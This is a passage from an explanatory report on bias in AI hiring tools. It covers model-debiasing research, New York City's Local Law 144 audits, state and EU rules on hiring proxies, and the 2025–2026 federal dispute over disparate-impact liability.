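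The edit lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. That test does not measure whether a model can still pick the better candidate for payroll supervisor. The study covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, so an employer worried about age or disability would have to find and test the directions for those traits itself.

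Later work suggests that more thorough removal has larger side effects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) replaced the representation of gender in Llama-2-7B, an older open model. A new classifier's accuracy at recovering the original gender fell from 78.1% to 63.3%, but accuracy for profession, which a screening model needs, also fell from 56.2% to 49.5%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias can make others worse, so a hospital that edits its model to reduce sex bias should measure racial bias again afterwards.

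### Choosing among equally accurate models

Two models can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes about different people. Suppose the hospital's vendor tests two models on 500 men and 500 women, and each is right about 800 of them:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 150 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 130 | 120 | 0.92 |

The vendor gives up no measured accuracy by choosing model B, the less discriminatory alternative. It can produce more models to choose from by changing the features, the settings or just the random starting point of training. The vendor uses group labels to choose between models, but no applicant's score depends on her sex, which probably makes this approach legally safer than adjusting scores.

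Black, Koepke and Kim (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that this matters in a disparate-impact case because, even if an employer justifies its procedure, the plaintiff can still point to an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less unequal effect. Black and colleagues want alternatives considered earlier, when the employer justifies its model, because they think it makes little sense to call a model necessary if reasonable effort would have turned up a fairer one that is just as accurate.

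The search's results depend on what the employer counts as equally accurate. Sharma mentions an argument from lending that a firm need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, and the firm defines that objective. If accuracy means agreement with biased decisions, the search will also reject models that would have chosen better people. The selected model may also have come out ahead by chance, as in pymetrics' search for a model that passed. With 500 men and 500 women, model B's ratio of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.1, so the vendor should check the ratio on new applicants.

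### Rewriting the criteria and the target

All these methods start with a model that has learned from everything in the application, then try to remove some of that information. Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that mattered, such as grades, past courses and work experience, and had language models score each application on them. The admissions model used only these scores, which they call rubric embeddings. The scores predicted an applicant's sex with an AUROC of only 0.62.

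To test the method, the researchers treated the staff's own scores as correct and biased the training data by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by up to 2.5 points on average. They then compared the top 20% of applicants under each model. With ordinary embeddings, the share of women fell to almost zero at the highest level of bias. The rubric models produced the most balanced classes, with the highest original scores. Adding ordinary embeddings to the rubric improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original ones. This is direct evidence that some of the accuracy an employer loses by discarding proxies is accuracy at predicting biased scores.

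The comparison also showed a weakness in a popular remedy, which is to score a male and a female version of each application and average the two scores. The resulting model passes any name-swap test that uses the same changes, but it admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric models did, and the class it admitted was weaker. The embedding model had rated female versions higher, apparently because gender served as a proxy for qualifications it did not capture, and averaging removed that advantage.

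The results come from one master's programme, and the researchers added the bias themselves. The results also depend on what goes into the rubric. In a further test, the simulated bias favoured people who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included the subject of an applicant's degree, so the models learned to favour those subjects and the quality of the class fell. A hospital that put "bachelor's degree" in its rubric would likewise keep rejecting Joan, even though its model would be more transparent.

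For the payroll job, the rubric could instead work like a set of affirmative filters that check for experience running a large payroll, dealing with taxes in more than one state and reconciling accounts. The hospital would include an unbroken career as a criterion only if it had evidence that this mattered.

The training target needs the same scrutiny. Isley and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future spending as a measure of how much care they needed. White patients spent more than Black patients who were equally sick, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Better features would not have fixed this error, because it was in the target. In hiring, the hospital could replace "was hired" as the target with the number of payroll errors an employee makes in the first year, although it would have that number only for the people it hired.

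Results from the supervised payroll exercise would be a better target in this respect, because they also cover applicants the hospital rejects after the exercise. But with 20 applicants per vacancy, collecting 1,000 results would take 50 vacancies. Until then, the hospital could set the weights on its criteria by hand and check them against each new group of results.

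## New York City's audit law and other rules on hiring proxies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish how some of their hiring software treats different groups. If Joan Pruitt's hospital were in the city, it could use a covered tool only if an independent auditor had tested it within the past year. The hospital would also have to post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The city set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to CIO Dive. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of employers' responses, calls Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products.

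### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. They must also produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment. The city's rules define narrowly how far the output must influence the decision. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence.

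If the hospital gave a match score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, it would therefore probably not need an audit. The law probably doesn't cover a knockout question about degrees either, because the hospital wrote the rule itself and no model derived it from data.

An employer with a covered tool must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The employer has to list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, which is the closest the law comes to requiring disclosure of a proxy. But an employer could accurately list "experience" for a model that penalises employment gaps, without warning Joan that her 26 months away from paid work might count against her. The employer must also explain in the notice how to ask for a different selection process, but doesn't have to provide one.

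### The ratios an auditor must publish

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race and by the two combined. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with

scoring rate = share of the group scoring above the median of the whole sample

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, well below the four-fifths threshold, and still comply.

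Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can understate the gap in who gets interviewed. In the earlier example, two groups' average scores differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the groups are equally large, about 55% of one and 45% of the other score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. If the hospital interviews only the ten highest scorers out of 250 applicants, about 5% of the first group and 2.9% of the second get an interview, a ratio of 0.58, which the law does not require the hospital to publish.

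An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if the jobs differ. Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual jobs, as it did in the pymetrics data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they studied. They also found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and that these audits probably shared some underlying results. A rejected JetBlue applicant can't tell from such an audit how much of the data came from JetBlue.

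If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. Some audits used applicant scores from a random-number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large sample, however the tool scores real applicants.

### What the ratios cannot show

An audit also can't show which feature causes a difference in selection rates. A tool that penalises employment gaps and one that rewards a payroll certificate could recommend the same percentage of men as each other, and the same percentage of women. Their published tables would be identical, although the employer would have a much better reason for using the certificate if it predicted good work.

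The law does not require figures for age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues on how industry lobbying influenced this omission. Joan, who was 47, could not tell from the hospital's audit whether its software gave older applicants lower scores.

The auditor also does not have to check whether people with higher scores do the job better. A tool that chose applicants at random would have excellent impact ratios, even though its choices would not predict job performance. Some vendors still make broad claims about their audits. One wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

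### What 116 audits contained

The city has no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the six authors worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination, but the researchers have published their data and code so that others can check the counts.

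Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets the law's definition, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or has concluded that it doesn't apply. A low number of audits therefore doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be about 56%. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

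Missing data make all these figures less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if every unknown applicant belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (known + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

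Suppose a tool advances 550 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 400 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.91, and another 600 applicants have not given their race. If all 600 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1.45. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure is a more reasonable estimate of how many ratios are in doubt, though it still allows for the worst possible result within each group.

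### The Comptroller's audit and enforcement in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called it "ineffective".

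The most detailed account is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting. The firm sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

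The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations. Researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had listed those companies because the companies had published audits, so the review could not catch an employer that failed to publish a required audit, which is probably the more serious violation.

Relying on complaints suits this law poorly because applicants seldom know that software has scored them. The Comptroller made the same point in an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to investigate why it received so few complaints.

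In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement by the department under its commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff. The firm's prediction covers the department's work in general. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees, but the study itself gives applicants no new rights.

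### California and Illinois name the proxy

California's regulations on automated decisions, in force since 1 October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. According to the National Law Review, employers may not use an automated system or selection criteria that discriminate on a basis that state law protects, including race, sex, age and disability.

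The definition has no numerical threshold, and an ordinary correlation would be a bad choice for one. Suppose 1,300 of 10,000 applicants are Black, and ten applicants, all of them Black, attended Morehouse College. Attending Morehouse identifies an applicant's race perfectly in this group, but the correlation between attendance and race is only 0.08 because so few Black applicants went there. The correlation between employment gaps and sex in the earlier example is 0.25, so a court that relied on correlation alone would consider gaps a closer proxy than Morehouse. Sharma's test, which scores a feature by its most revealing value, would rank Morehouse as the closer proxy.

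The rules also require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's announcement, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). These records would help an applicant who needed to prove that software had scored her. A test or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may also count as an unlawful medical inquiry, so a vendor of game-based screening would have to consider what its games reveal about applicants as well as whom they reject.

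Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbid employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. They also require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The ZIP code rule is easy to understand, but redundant encoding makes it easy to get around. An employer could replace a list of ZIP codes with a five-mile limit, like the one in the earlier call-centre example, and still have an impact ratio of 0.5. It would have to defend that limit under the broader ban on discriminatory use, so that ban probably matters more to applicants.

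### Intent, reasonable care and the EU's high-risk category

Under some laws, liability depends on the employer's purpose or precautions rather than on the use of a particular feature. Texas forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. In April 2026 the National Law Review reported that, under the Texas statute, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. A Texas employer could know that its filter on employment gaps rejects more women and still not violate the statute, unless someone could show that it intended this result.

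Colorado's 2024 act instead created a duty of reasonable care for those who deploy high-risk AI systems. Legislators postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and the June date still applied when the National Law Review compared the act with the Texas law.

The European Union's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk if it filters applications or evaluates candidates. Developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and they must design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must have trained people oversee the system and must tell applicants about its use. The act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as race or health, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could help fill the kind of gaps in group data that weaken American audits.

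These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. Because the dates in both Colorado and the EU have been subject to revision, employers should check the current text of each law.

### The federal case against disparate impact

While these governments were adding duties, the US federal government was withdrawing from the disparate-impact doctrine. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The EEOC then announced that from 30 September 2025 it would no longer investigate cases based solely on disparate impact.

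The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes, and that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. The opinion argues that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, employers will protect themselves by adjusting the results by race.

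Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others, because the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable.

The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits. An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. The plaintiff must also identify an alternative that has a less unequal effect and serves the employer equally well, taking cost into account.

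Under these limits, a proxy for ability would need almost no evidence. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. It explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests, but the Court's decision did not depend on intent.

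The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A presumption in the employer's favour relieves it of much of that burden. In the opinion's own summary of the statute, the plaintiff proposes an alternative only after the employer has justified its practice, yet the opinion concludes that there can be no liability without evidence of an alternative.

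The opinion's constitutional argument is stronger. It relies on a 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court narrowed a similar rule about discriminatory results in voting law. The opinion's complaint about validation has some merit too, because the federal guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one common kind of validation study. A hospital that hires one payroll supervisor every few years could not realistically produce such a study alone.

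The opinion's direct effect is limited for now. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The opinion does not address age claims, so it does not directly help Workday against the age collective. But the EEOC has continued to withdraw guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that it later revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

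### The states' reply

Fourteen state attorneys general, including those of New York, California and Illinois, responded on 17 September 2026 with the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. The guidance argues that presidents and federal agencies cannot use orders or memoranda to rewrite laws that Congress or the states have passed. It calls disparate-impact liability a constitutional tool that removes unjustified barriers and can expose hidden intentional discrimination. It also argues that the doctrine does not require equal outcomes, because an employer can justify an unequal effect by the needs of the job.

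An opinion cannot repeal a statute, but the constitutional question remains open. If the courts decided that liability for unequal effects pushes employers into racial discrimination, state laws could be vulnerable too, since the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that the 2025 executive order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state rules. DCI Consulting reports that some states have adopted the federal selection guidelines, so the four-fifths rule could still apply there even if the EEOC rescinds it.

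Employers have to act before the courts decide, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for them to choose whether to keep testing hiring software for unintentional bias. In California, by contrast, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant to its defence. New York City requires every covered tool to be tested for bias by race and sex.

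The hospital's difficulty grows once it has a result. Suppose its vendor offers two equally accurate models, and one has a much better impact ratio for Black applicants. Under the Justice Department's reasoning, choosing that model to change the racial balance could be intentional discrimination. But under the same opinion, refusing an equally effective alternative with a less unequal effect can support an inference of intentional discrimination.

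The hospital would be legally safer if it changed a criterion because of evidence about the work. If people with employment gaps run a payroll as well as anyone else, the hospital can cite that as its reason to stop penalising gaps, whatever the effect on the ratios. Neither the Justice Department's argument nor the states' is a reason to keep the penalty.
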